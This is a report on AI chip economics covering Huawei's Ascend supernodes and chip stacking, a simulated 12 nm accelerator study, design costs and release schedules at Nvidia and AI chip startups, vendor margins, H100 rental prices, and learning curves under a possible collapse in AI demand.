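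### Deliveries and outside evidence

By September 2025 Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems. A year later it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. Wallstreetcn identifies them as 950 systems, which seems less likely because those had only recently gone on sale.

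If all 1,000 contained 384 of the 910C chips, their combined 16-bit peak would equal that of 120,000 GB200s, which would cost about $4.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent more than ten times that amount on GB200s and GB300s in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Huawei also sells Ascend chips in ordinary servers, so this comparison understates its total output. It could apparently sell more, since *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admits supply can't keep up with demand.

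Nearly all the performance figures come from Huawei itself. One piece of outside evidence, which predates the 950, is an August 2025 Financial Times report that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Better evidence may come soon, because TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began renting out 950 clusters to overseas customers on November 30.

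### Folding circuits instead of shrinking them

Huawei hopes to get around its lack of EUV machines by stacking circuits. *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Its method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit into two layers and joins them by hybrid bonding, replacing long horizontal wires with short vertical ones.

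The first product is a phone processor, the Kirin 2026. Huawei's figures, reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, show density rising from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The processor's AI block uses 66 percent less power at the same overall speed, because Huawei used the extra room for more cores, each running more slowly at a lower voltage.

The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. The transistors are no smaller, so Huawei still has to pay for the silicon in both layers, as well as the bonding. Stacking also concentrates heat. In one block, power fell by 25 percent but area by 40 percent, so the heat per square millimetre rose by about a quarter. That will be much harder to manage in an accelerator drawing hundreds of watts than in a phone. Huawei nevertheless says the 970 and 980 will build on this approach.

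### A 12 nm chip on paper

*Defying Moore* asks how much a designer would lose by staying at 12 nm. It divides a program's running time into three parts, limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth or delays, and estimates how much newer transistors would speed up each one:

speedup = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic speedup + bandwidth share ÷ bandwidth speedup + delay share ÷ delay speedup)

Going from 12 nm to 3 nm fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits on the chip and runs them 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because a 12 nm chip can use the same memory. Delays improve by some power of the increase in circuits, here the square root. For a language model, the calculation is:

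| Limited by | Share of time at 12 nm | Speedup at 3 nm | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 64% | 14.5 | 4.4% |
| Memory bandwidth | 26% | 1 | 26% |
| Delays | 10% | 2.6 | 3.9% |
| Whole program | 100% | 2.9 | 34% |

The study therefore estimates the gain from three generations of transistors at 2.9-fold or less, far below the eightfold that Moore's law would suggest. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is only 1.45-fold.

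To check the formula, the researchers used it to predict how much faster the A100 would run six AI programs than the V100. They predicted a 2.3-fold gain for the language model BERT and measured 2.1-fold. For a recommendation model, they predicted 1.8-fold and measured 1.2-fold. These predictions are fairly good, but the researchers used the actual arithmetic speeds and bandwidths of both chips, and the A100 has 1.7 times the V100's memory bandwidth. The test therefore supports the formula but doesn't show that 14.5 is the right number for arithmetic or that bandwidth would stay fixed.

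Fixed bandwidth would limit the gain to 3.8-fold even if arithmetic and delays took no time. If both chips had memory twice as fast, the gain from transistors would rise from 2.9-fold to 4.1-fold. It would also rise for programs that spend a larger share of their time on arithmetic, such as those reading long prompts. With 90 percent of the time spent on arithmetic and 10 percent on memory, the formula gives 6.2-fold. The 2.9-fold limit therefore applies to one balance of arithmetic and memory, not to language models in general.

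The second half of the study proposes a specialized 12 nm design called Galileo. It is a grid of small processors that push data to one another, without the large register files and 64-bit circuits of a GPU. The researchers simulated two versions:

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area, mm² | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
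| Memory | 16 GB | 40 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Rated power | 200 W | 250 W | 350 W | 350 W |

On average, G7 was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training. G5 was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, although it was slower at training BERT, where the H100 used FP8. Most of the advantage comes from keeping the arithmetic circuits busier with less memory traffic.

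Nobody has built either chip, so the study compares simulated chips with real hardware running mature software. The H100 in the table is the slower plug-in card, not the 989-TFLOP/s version common in AI data centres. The tests also used single chips and small models. A language model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need at least three G5s just to hold them, and the study leaves out communication between chips.

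The energy claims are the least convincing. The study claims that G7 is seven times as energy-efficient as the A100 at running models, but a 2.5-fold speedup at the chips' rated power would make it only 3.1 times as efficient. For G5, the study claims a factor of 3.8, while the rated power implies 1.4. The larger figures depend on a model of power use that has not been tested against a physical chip.

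Even if Galileo worked as simulated, Nvidia could copy its best ideas at 4 nm. Better design would then raise the performance of both companies' chips without closing Huawei's gap with Nvidia.

### Stalled nodes with strong demand

Huawei's experience suggests that if process nodes stopped improving but demand stayed high, total computing power would keep growing, because customers would pay for more chips, faster links and more electricity. Performance per dollar would improve much less. Larger systems don't lower the cost of network switches per chip, which Zuo and colleagues found to be the same for supernodes of 192 and 384 chips.

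If process nodes stopped improving, a leading company would probably progress more slowly than Huawei's roadmap suggests. Nvidia and others had already shown that 4-bit arithmetic was worth building, so Huawei could adopt it with much less risk, whereas a leading company would have to find new ideas. Huawei also hasn't said which process its future chips will use, so some of the planned doubling may come from better transistors.

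Huawei sells everything it can make, in a market that export controls partly protect from competition, so this case cannot show what would happen if demand fell. Proposed changes to US rules could weaken that protection by giving Chinese buyers better alternatives to Ascend. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the changes could shrink the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

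If AI orders collapsed, Huawei's other businesses could still support some of the work. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*, so phone sales could keep funding LogicFolding. Its optical links draw on three decades of making telecoms equipment, and it began developing its supernode network in 2019, before the chatbot boom. But phone and telecoms customers have no use for a supernode with thousands of AI chips.

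## What a new chip costs to design and who pays

Design is a fixed cost, the same whether a company sells a thousand chips or a million, so the design cost per chip rises if sales fall. Huawei can spread some of its design costs over phones and telecoms equipment, but most makers of AI accelerators have to recover theirs from AI sales.

### What the money buys

Engineers first decide how to divide the chip among arithmetic, memory and links, then describe the circuits in code. Other engineers simulate the circuits to find errors, because an error that reaches manufacturing can delay the chip by months. Physical designers turn the code into a layout, using design tools licensed from a few specialist suppliers. The factory then makes masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A full set can cost tens of millions of dollars at the newest nodes. Finally, the company tests the first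 chips and writes the compilers and kernels that customers need.

The arithmetic circuits are a small part of this work. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally described a bioinformatics chip he had built with a student and said an engineer could write the code for its core in an afternoon. The hard part was everything around the core, such as the memory system and the on-chip network. A new kind of chip is therefore expensive even when its central idea is simple. Nvidia can add circuits to a GPU that already has these parts, while a startup has to build or license them.

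### Three estimates of different things

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the best-known figure in a CNBC interview in March 2024. TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU* quotes him as saying the research budget for the Blackwell generation was "probably something like $10 billion".

A summary of Dally's Singapore talk puts the effort of designing a new GPU much lower, at 3,000 person-years. NVIDIA (2026) reports spending $18.5 billion on research in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, when 31,000 of its 42,000 employees worked in research and development. That is about $600,000 per research and development employee, including computing as well as pay. At this rate, 3,000 person-years would cost about $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of Huang's figure.

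The consultancy International Business Strategies gave an even lower estimate, about $540 million for a typical 5 nm chip and its software, compared with $51 million at 28 nm. A typical chip is much simpler than an AI accelerator.

Huang's figure probably covers the whole Blackwell platform, which includes network chips, racks and software. Nvidia spent $16 billion on all research in the two fiscal years before the interview, including work for gamers and carmakers. $10 billion is a believable share of that for a platform but not for one GPU. According to Newsio (2024), Huang also said Nvidia had to invent new technology for Blackwell. Later chips can reuse some of it.

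AI tools may lower these costs. For each new manufacturing process, Nvidia has to adapt a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits. Tom's Hardware reports that this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and that an AI system now does it overnight on one GPU. The saving is less than seven person-years, or 0.2 percent of Dally's total, so AI would have to take over much larger tasks to reduce design costs substantially. Kumar suggests other ways to cut costs, including open-source design tools and subsidized facilities that small companies could share.

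### How much Nvidia could still afford

The table uses figures from edgar.tools' *NVIDIA CORP* for fiscal years, which end in January. The last row is an estimate.

| Fiscal year | Research spending | Revenue | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.3 billion | $26.9 billion | 20% |
| 2023 | $7.3 billion | $27.0 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | $8.7 billion | $60.9 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | $12.9 billion | $130.5 billion | 10% |
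| 2026 | $18.5 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| 2027 | about $29 billion | about $424 billion | 7% |

The estimate for 2027 starts from operating expenses. NVIDIA reported $7.6 billion, $8.4 billion and $9.2 billion for the first three quarters. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the company's forecast of about $11 billion for the fourth. Research made up 80 percent of operating expenses the year before.

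Revenue has grown much faster than research spending, so Nvidia could lose a lot of sales without having to cut research. If its revenue halved, its current research budget would be 14 percent of revenue, the same share as in fiscal 2024. Nvidia could also stop buying back shares. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the third quarter alone, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is nearly as much as it probably spends on research in a year.

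Losing all data-centre sales would be far worse. Nvidia's other businesses brought in $8.2 billion in the third quarter, or about $33 billion a year. If Nvidia spent 20 percent of that on research, as it did with its revenue in fiscal 2022, its research budget would be $6.6 billion. Nvidia finished the H100 on a similar budget, but gamers would have little reason to pay for its successor, and some of the $33 billion comes from AI workstations and robotics.

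The speed of the fall would matter too. Nvidia has $390 billion in supply commitments, according to secwatch.observer, about 13 times its yearly research spending. When the US government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted inventory and orders, equal to a quarter of that year's research budget. A general collapse could leave it with far larger bills when it needed cash for new designs.

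### Spreading the cost over chips

Accountants call spreading a one-time cost over many units amortization:

design cost per chip = total design cost ÷ number of chips sold

| Chips sold | $540 million design | $1.8 billion design | $10 billion design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $108 | $360 | $2,000 |
| 500,000 | $1,080 | $3,600 | $20,000 |
| 50,000 | $10,800 | $36,000 | $200,000 |

If 5 million chips are sold, a $10 billion design adds $2,000 to the cost of each, a small part of the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang gave as Blackwell's price. (He later qualified that price because Nvidia sells whole systems, CFO Dive reported.) If only 500,000 are sold, it adds $20,000, about three times what Epoch AI estimates a B200 costs to make. Raymond James analysts put the manufacturing cost at a similar $6,000, according to ITC.ua. At 500,000 sales, design and manufacturing would together cost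 around $26,000 per chip, leaving little profit at the bottom of Huang's price range.

Blackwell has sold well enough to avoid this problem. NBC Miami reported that the four largest cloud companies had bought 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs by March 2025. Nvidia was counting each package as two GPUs, so this meant 1.8 million packages, already enough to bring the design cost down to about $5,600 per package.

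More frequent releases raise the design cost per chip, because each design has less time to sell. Suppose every design costs $10 billion:

| Chips sold per year | New design every two years | New design every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $2,000 per chip | $4,000 per chip |
| 250,000 | $20,000 per chip | $40,000 per chip |

At the lower volume, a yearly release would cost $40,000 per chip in design alone, as much as the highest price Huang quoted for Blackwell. To get back to $4,000, the company would have to sell each design for ten years or cut the budget to $1 billion. It might do some of both by designing only a GPU, for $1.8 billion every two years, which would bring the design cost to $3,600 per chip.

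Design costs affect Nvidia's decisions about its next chip. Once it has paid for a design, it gains by selling any chip for more than it costs to make and deliver, even if the price never repays the research. In a market collapse, buyers could therefore get very cheap chips while Nvidia cancels their successors.

### From two years to one

Nvidia took three years to go from the V100 to the A100, two more to reach the H100 and another two to reach Blackwell. In 2024 it began planning a release every year. *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026* (King and Savov, 2024) reported the plan for Blackwell's successor before Blackwell had shipped in volume. AMD announced a yearly schedule in the same month.

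| Release | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, 2024 | more and faster memory, same processor as the H100 |
| Nvidia GB200, 2024 | second die, 4-bit arithmetic, 72-GPU rack |
| Nvidia GB300, 2025 | more memory, faster 4-bit arithmetic, less 64-bit |
| Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | new process node, HBM4, faster NVLink |
| AMD MI325X, 2024 | more and faster memory, same processor as the MI300X |
| AMD MI350 series, 2025 | new process node, 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic |
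| AMD MI400 series, planned for 2026 | HBM4, 72-GPU rack |

A yearly schedule doesn't require a completely new chip each year. The H200, GB300 and MI325X all reuse most of an earlier design, so they cost much less than $10 billion each to design. The doubling in the table above is therefore an upper limit.

Short schedules leave little time to fix mistakes. In 2024, Nvidia had to change one of Blackwell's masks because too few chips worked, which delayed volume shipments. Nvidia warns investors that the complexity of its product changes can delay production, and that customers may put off buying a new generation.

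Rubin's schedule has been disputed for months. Three months after Huang showed the 144-GPU Kyber rack on stage, it was reported delayed (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). At a Tokyo event in July, Huang rejected reports of manufacturing delays (Hsiao, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*, 2026), but he did not address Kyber (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). Suppliers told Tu that a late rack was unlikely to change the chips' schedule.

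By November 17, Nvidia had shipped its first 72-GPU Rubin racks, which were going to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Huang had already stepped down, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called the roadmap "on track". The shipments are consistent with reports that large volumes may not arrive until 2027, since a first shipment can be very small.

### What a slower schedule would lose

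Faster releases have not clearly produced faster progress. Comparing peak speeds without sparsity over two-year steps gives:

| Step | 16-bit gain | Gain in a shorter format |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, 2020–2022 | 3.2 | 3.2 (8-bit) |
| H100 to GB200, 2022–2024 | 2.5 | 2.5 (8-bit) |
| GB200 to Rubin, 2024–2026 | 1.6 | 3.5 (4-bit) |

The last step included an extra release, the GB300. Progress in 4-bit arithmetic was slightly faster than in the earlier steps, but progress in 16-bit arithmetic was much slower. Nvidia seems to have spread a similar amount of improvement over more releases, though three steps are too few to be sure.

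If the underlying technology keeps improving at the same rate, releasing chips less often mostly delays the gains. The newest chip on sale is on average six months old with yearly releases and a year old with releases every two years. At the 41 percent yearly growth in 16-bit speed per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the extra six months leaves buyers with about 16 percent less performance per dollar on average, and this gap does not keep widening.

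The loss would grow every year if the company also cut the research behind its chips. Process nodes and memory might still improve for other customers, but nobody would be developing the next number format or scale-up network. Engineers would move to other jobs, and the company would have to rebuild its teams if it later wanted to resume. A two-year schedule would therefore be a much smaller setback if the company kept its research staff than if it cut them to save money.

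### Four startups

Startups have to pay to develop a chip and its software before they can sell either, and investors' willingness to fund them can change quickly. US chip startups raised $881 million in the first eight months of 2023, down from $1.79 billion in the first nine months of 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. Funding fell even though demand for AI chips was soaring, probably because Nvidia's dominance made investors doubt that anyone else would get the orders.

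| Company | Design | Funding and customers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | processor with a large on-chip memory | raised about $700 million; revenue of $2.7 million in 2022 | SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million |
| Cerebras | one chip the size of a whole wafer | one Abu Dhabi company, G42, supplied 87% of revenue in early 2024 | OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy over $10 billion of computing |
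| Groq | chip that keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory | raised $750 million in September 2025 | Nvidia licensed its technology in December 2025, reportedly for $20 billion |
| Lightmatter | arithmetic with light, later optical links | raised $850 million by late 2024 | now concentrates on links between chips |

Graphcore had working chips and was early to use hybrid bonding in a processor, but it sold very few. Its 2022 revenue would have paid four or five of Nvidia's research staff for a year. Cerebras had a similar problem, with demand concentrated in a few customers, until it found others who would pay for very fast replies. Cerebras raised $1.1 billion in September 2025, more than all US chip startups raised in those eight months of 2023, by PitchBook's count.

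Groq's technology reached a larger market through Nvidia, a competitor. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* describes its deal with Groq as a non-exclusive licence, and Nvidia now includes Groq's chips in the Vera Rubin platform. Nvidia already had the racks, software and customer base that a startup would have needed years to build. If AI sales had been falling, Nvidia would have had much less reason to pay for another way of generating replies.

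Cerebras has the best market outside AI of the four companies. Researchers from US national laboratories used its wafer-sized chip to simulate atoms in metals 179 times as fast as the supercomputer Frontier. But a laboratory might buy only a few such machines. Lightmatter can sell links instead of processors, though most of the buyers are AI data centres. Etched raised $120 million in 2024 for a chip that runs only transformers, the design behind most language models. It would have almost nothing to sell if AI demand collapsed.

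### Google and Amazon

NVIDIA lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud companies that design their own AI chips. These companies don't have to earn back the design cost by selling chips. They can save money by avoiding Nvidia's markup:

chips needed to break even = design cost ÷ saving per chip

If a $30,000 Nvidia chip costs $6,000 to make, a buyer that could make an equally good one for the same amount would save $24,000 per chip. It would recover a $1.8 billion design cost after 75,000 chips. The real number is higher because Google and Amazon also pay outside firms for design help, and their chips may not suit every program. Still, both companies use enough accelerators to justify designing their own.

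Their other income lets them fund chips more steadily than startups can. Alphabet earned $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so about five weeks' profit could pay for a $10 billion chip generation. Google built its first TPU for speech recognition and other services it already ran, years before chatbots. Amazon's chip division also designs general-purpose server processors and networking cards, so it can share engineers and tools across products that ordinary cloud customers use.

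However, Google and Amazon might design fewer of their own chips even if they could still afford to. If a collapse forced Nvidia to cut its price to $12,000, they would save only $6,000 per chip by using their own designs, and the break-even point would rise to 300,000 chips just when they needed fewer. They might keep small teams working on chips for search, advertising and recommendations, but buy Nvidia's unsold stock for everything else.

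## Chip prices, vendor margins and learning curves

Nvidia could cut its prices deeply because it sells its best GPUs for about five times what they cost to make. If AI demand collapsed, most of that markup could disappear within months. For buyers, a cheaper chip is as good as a faster one, but the gain from removing the markup can't be repeated.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the chip's production cost with reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the other four rows.

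| Component | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in faulty packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power parts and assembly | about $500 | 8% |

Few of these costs are public, so Epoch AI gave each a plausible range and estimated the total by repeatedly picking a random value from every range and adding them up. A hand calculation using the middle of each range gives nearly the same total. The B200 has 192 GB of memory, which costs $2,880 at $15 per gigabyte. A $17,000 wafer holds about 64 dies, and if 60 percent of them work, the B200's two dies cost $885. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, the dies and memory lost in faulty packages add about $940 to the cost of each working package.

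The cost of packaging is harder to estimate because neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes a price for it. Epoch AI started with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, estimated how much of it came from Nvidia's CoWoS orders, and divided that by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units it expected Nvidia to ship.

Packaging yields and memory prices have since changed. If yields are now above 98 percent, as TrendForce reports for larger packages, the loss from faulty packages falls to under $100 and the total to about $5,500. But if memory rises to three times the old price per gigabyte, which is within TrendForce's forecast for 2027, a B200 would cost around $11,000 to make even with the better yields. The estimate also excludes research, software, networking and the rest of the server.

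### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. A chip that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000 has a gross margin of 82 percent. Patel, Xie and Tseng put the H100's gross margin higher, at over 85 percent, in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (March 2024).

Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier. This is lower than the chip's own margin partly because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, whose other parts probably carry smaller markups. According to secwatch.observer, the company expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter. Expensive memory is a likely reason for the drop.

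Operating income, which is what remains after research and other running costs, was $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. If Nvidia kept selling the same number of products at the same cost, it could cut every price by two-thirds, to about $11,600 for a $35,000 chip, and still pay for all its research. A fall in prices alone would therefore reduce profits long before it forced cuts to research. In a real collapse, though, Nvidia would also sell far fewer chips.

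### Why TPUs and Trainium look cheaper

By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. But the prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, with no markup for the designer.

A rough correction for vendor margin removes the TPU v6e's advantage. If Google sold the chip at an 80 percent margin, buyers would pay five times what Google pays, and its score would drop to about 1.2, below the GB200's 1.8. This comparison is slightly unfair to the TPU, because Google's cost already includes its partner's profit and Epoch AI's measure gives Nvidia full credit for 4-bit arithmetic. Avoiding Nvidia's markup saves Google money, but that saving is weak evidence that TPUs cost less to build. Google and Broadcom have recently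 started selling TPUs to outside customers, and those prices will be a better test.

### From $35,000 to $8,000

Suppose AI demand collapses and the price of a B200 falls from $35,000 to $8,000. Performance per dollar rises by 35,000 ÷ 8,000, or 4.4 times, although nobody has improved the chip. At Epoch AI's trend of 49 percent a year, the same gain would take 3.7 years:

years = log(4.4) ÷ log(1.49) = 3.7

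A second gain of that size would require a price of about $1,800, which is less than the cost of the memory. Nvidia might sell leftover stock at a loss, but it would not make more chips to sell at that price. From then on, performance per dollar could grow only as fast as chips improved or became cheaper to make.

The price cut also takes away most of the money for improving the chips, because gross profit per chip falls from $28,600 to $1,600. Nvidia could recover the cost of a $10 billion design by selling 350,000 chips at the old price, but would need to sell 6.25 million at the new one, which is more than all the Blackwell units in Epoch AI's estimate.

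The next table covers a buyer's first ten years after the price cut. The 10 and 25 percent rates are the low and high ends of the range that graphics card history suggests for chips without AI buyers.

| Yearly growth after the price cut | Years until the old trend catches up | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 4.4-fold |
| 10% | 4.9 | 11-fold |
| 25% | 8.4 | 41-fold |
| No price cut, 49% throughout | | 54-fold |

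A collapse would therefore leave buyers better off for four to eight years, then worse off. The price cut matters to the risk of an overhang after a short pause because it comes early and requires no research.

The gain would be smaller than 4.4-fold because a buyer also pays for servers, buildings and electricity. If those come to $15,000 per chip, the total cost falls from $50,000 to $23,000, and a dollar buys only 2.2 times as much.

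Used chips could push prices lower still. Lichtenberg and Kumar (2026), in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, point out that many AI companies have borrowed against the chips they own. If borrowers default, lenders may sell those chips all at once, which would lower the value of everyone else's collateral. A lender could sell a repossessed B200 for less than it cost to make. Buyers would then get very low prices on a fixed stock of chips, and Nvidia would struggle to sell new ones.

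### Earlier gluts

Graphics cards and memory have both had sharp price falls. In 2018 and again in 2022, cryptocurrency prices dropped, miners stopped buying graphics cards, and many sold the ones they had. Memory makers built too much capacity in 2018 and did not anticipate the fall in phone and PC sales in 2022. The company figures below come from annual and quarterly reports and cover the financial year that each slump hit hardest, except for the first write-down figure, which covers two quarters. The memory prices are TrendForce's contract prices for a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, and the card prices are approximate shop prices.

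| Glut | Price | Write-downs | Revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards, 2018 | AMD RX 580, over $400 to about $200 | Nvidia, $185 million | Nvidia, −7% | +19% |
| Graphics cards, 2022 | Nvidia RTX 3090 Ti, $1,999 to $1,099 | Nvidia, $2.2 billion | Nvidia, unchanged | +39% |
| DRAM, 2018–2019 | $8.19 to $2.81 | Micron, nothing comparable | Micron, −23% | +14% |
| DRAM, 2022–2023 | $3.41 to $1.30 | Micron, $1.8 billion | Micron, −49% | unchanged |

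Research spending did not fall in any of the four cases, which is fairly strong evidence that a price collapse does not immediately stop development. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year and still spent $3.1 billion on research, the same as the year before. It instead cut capital spending on factories and equipment from $12.1 billion to $7.7 billion. SK hynix planned to cut its capital spending by more than half.

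Nvidia had an easier time because it had customers outside gaming. Its gaming revenue fell by more than half in two quarters of 2022, but its data-centre revenue grew by about 40 percent over the year. In an AI collapse, sales would fall in the business that funds the rest of the company. The memory makers are a closer comparison because nearly all their products fell in price together, but they expected customers to return within a year or two, and they were right. The table has no example of how a company acts when it thinks its customers have left for good.

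The low prices did not last either. The DDR4 chip that cost $2.81 at the end of 2019 cost $4.10 in 2021, fell to a low of $1.30 in 2023, and rose above $9 by the end of 2025. When vendors cut capacity during a glut, prices can later rise enough to wipe out buyers' savings.

### Renting an H100

Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips, so rental rates show how the price they pay for computing power changes. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year H100 rental contracts, using a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The price history below is from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and shows the middle 50% of prices.

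| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or 44 percent, in about two and a half years. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which also includes list prices and gives more weight to the large cloud companies, fell further, from $6.62 in late 2023 to about $2.80 two years later. Cloud companies had plenty of H100s by then and expected Blackwell to make the chips obsolete, so they competed to rent them out.

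Then rental prices rose by almost 40 percent in five months. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to AI agents and image generators, which used far more computing power than before, and to rising memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed building. By March 2026 customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, a few of them until 2028.

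Later figures come from other sources and don't match exactly. On the trading platform Ornn, the price of renting an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to September 7, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The B200 rented for $6.75, about twice as much, and has a little over twice the H100's 16-bit speed, so the four-year-old H100 rented for nearly the same price per FLOP as the newer chip. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports. Advertised prices are less reliable because providers rarely change them and many customers negotiate.

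The market may be turning again. On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the preceding weeks. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its data centres, cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11 an hour (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Rents were still up over the year, but *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips 2026) notes that token prices had plunged and growth in AI spending had slowed sharply, even as people used more AI. Falling token prices leave AI companies with less to spend on each hour of computing, so high rents will be hard to sustain unless software keeps getting more tokens out of each chip.

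H100 rental prices fell from 2023 to 2025 without visibly harming research. Nvidia's research budget more than doubled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, because customers kept buying new chips while the old ones lost value. The chips' owners bear more of the risk. The investor Michael Burry warned in late 2025 that large technology companies would understate the depreciation of their equipment by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, Ma reports. Analysts at Alpine Macro disagreed, noting that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. Their view was supported by the rise in rental prices in 2026. A long glut would strengthen Burry's case, and large write-downs would make cloud companies less willing to buy the next generation of chips.

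### Wright's law

Once the markup has gone, chips can get cheaper only if they cost less to make. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building a plane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. The relationship is called Wright's law, or a learning curve:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

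Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated learning rates averaging about 20 percent (*b* ≈ 0.32) for seven generations of DRAM sold between 1974 and 1992. Firms learned about three times as much from making an extra chip themselves as from a competitor making one. Little of the learning carried over from one generation of DRAM to the next, so a memory maker that stopped production early in a new generation would give up most of that generation's savings.

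The effect of a slump depends on how quickly output grew beforehand. If output has been growing 2.5 times a year, the latest year accounts for 60 percent of everything ever made, and cumulative output equals 1.67 times that year's production. Another year at the same level raises the total to 2.67, or by a factor of 1.6. A year at one-tenth of that level raises it by a factor of only 1.06. With a 20 percent learning rate:

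| Output after the change | Cost reduction in the first year | Cost reduction over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5 times a year | about 25% | 77% |
| Stays flat | 14% | 36% |
| Drops by nine-tenths | 2% | 8% |

Learning therefore slows gradually when demand is flat and nearly stops when demand collapses. Neither slowdown matters much to buyers while markups are high. A 25 percent cut in the B200's production cost saves $1,600, which is less than 5 percent of a $35,000 price but 20 percent of an $8,000 price.

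No well-established learning rate exists for accelerators or HBM, but Epoch AI's sales figures allow a crude estimate for the H100 and H200, which it counts together. Their implied cumulative sales rose from about 0.9 million by the end of 2023 to 4.3 million by the end of 2025, a little over two doublings. The price fell by about 18 percent after inflation, or roughly 8 percent per doubling. Production costs may have fallen faster, because Nvidia had no need to pass on savings during a shortage. HBM prices are an even worse guide to costs, because they have been rising with demand. Packaging is a clearer example of learning, since raising its yield from 80 to 98 percent would save nearly $900 per B200, or 14 percent of the chip's production cost.

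### Does volume cause the savings?

A learning curve can fit the data well even if higher volume did not cause the savings. When output grows at a steady percentage rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in a straight line over time. A cost that falls 25 percent a year because engineers keep making discoveries can then look exactly like one that falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Lower costs can also raise volume, since cheaper products sell more. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two explanations on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law, the learning curve based on cumulative output, predicted costs only slightly better than a simple time trend.

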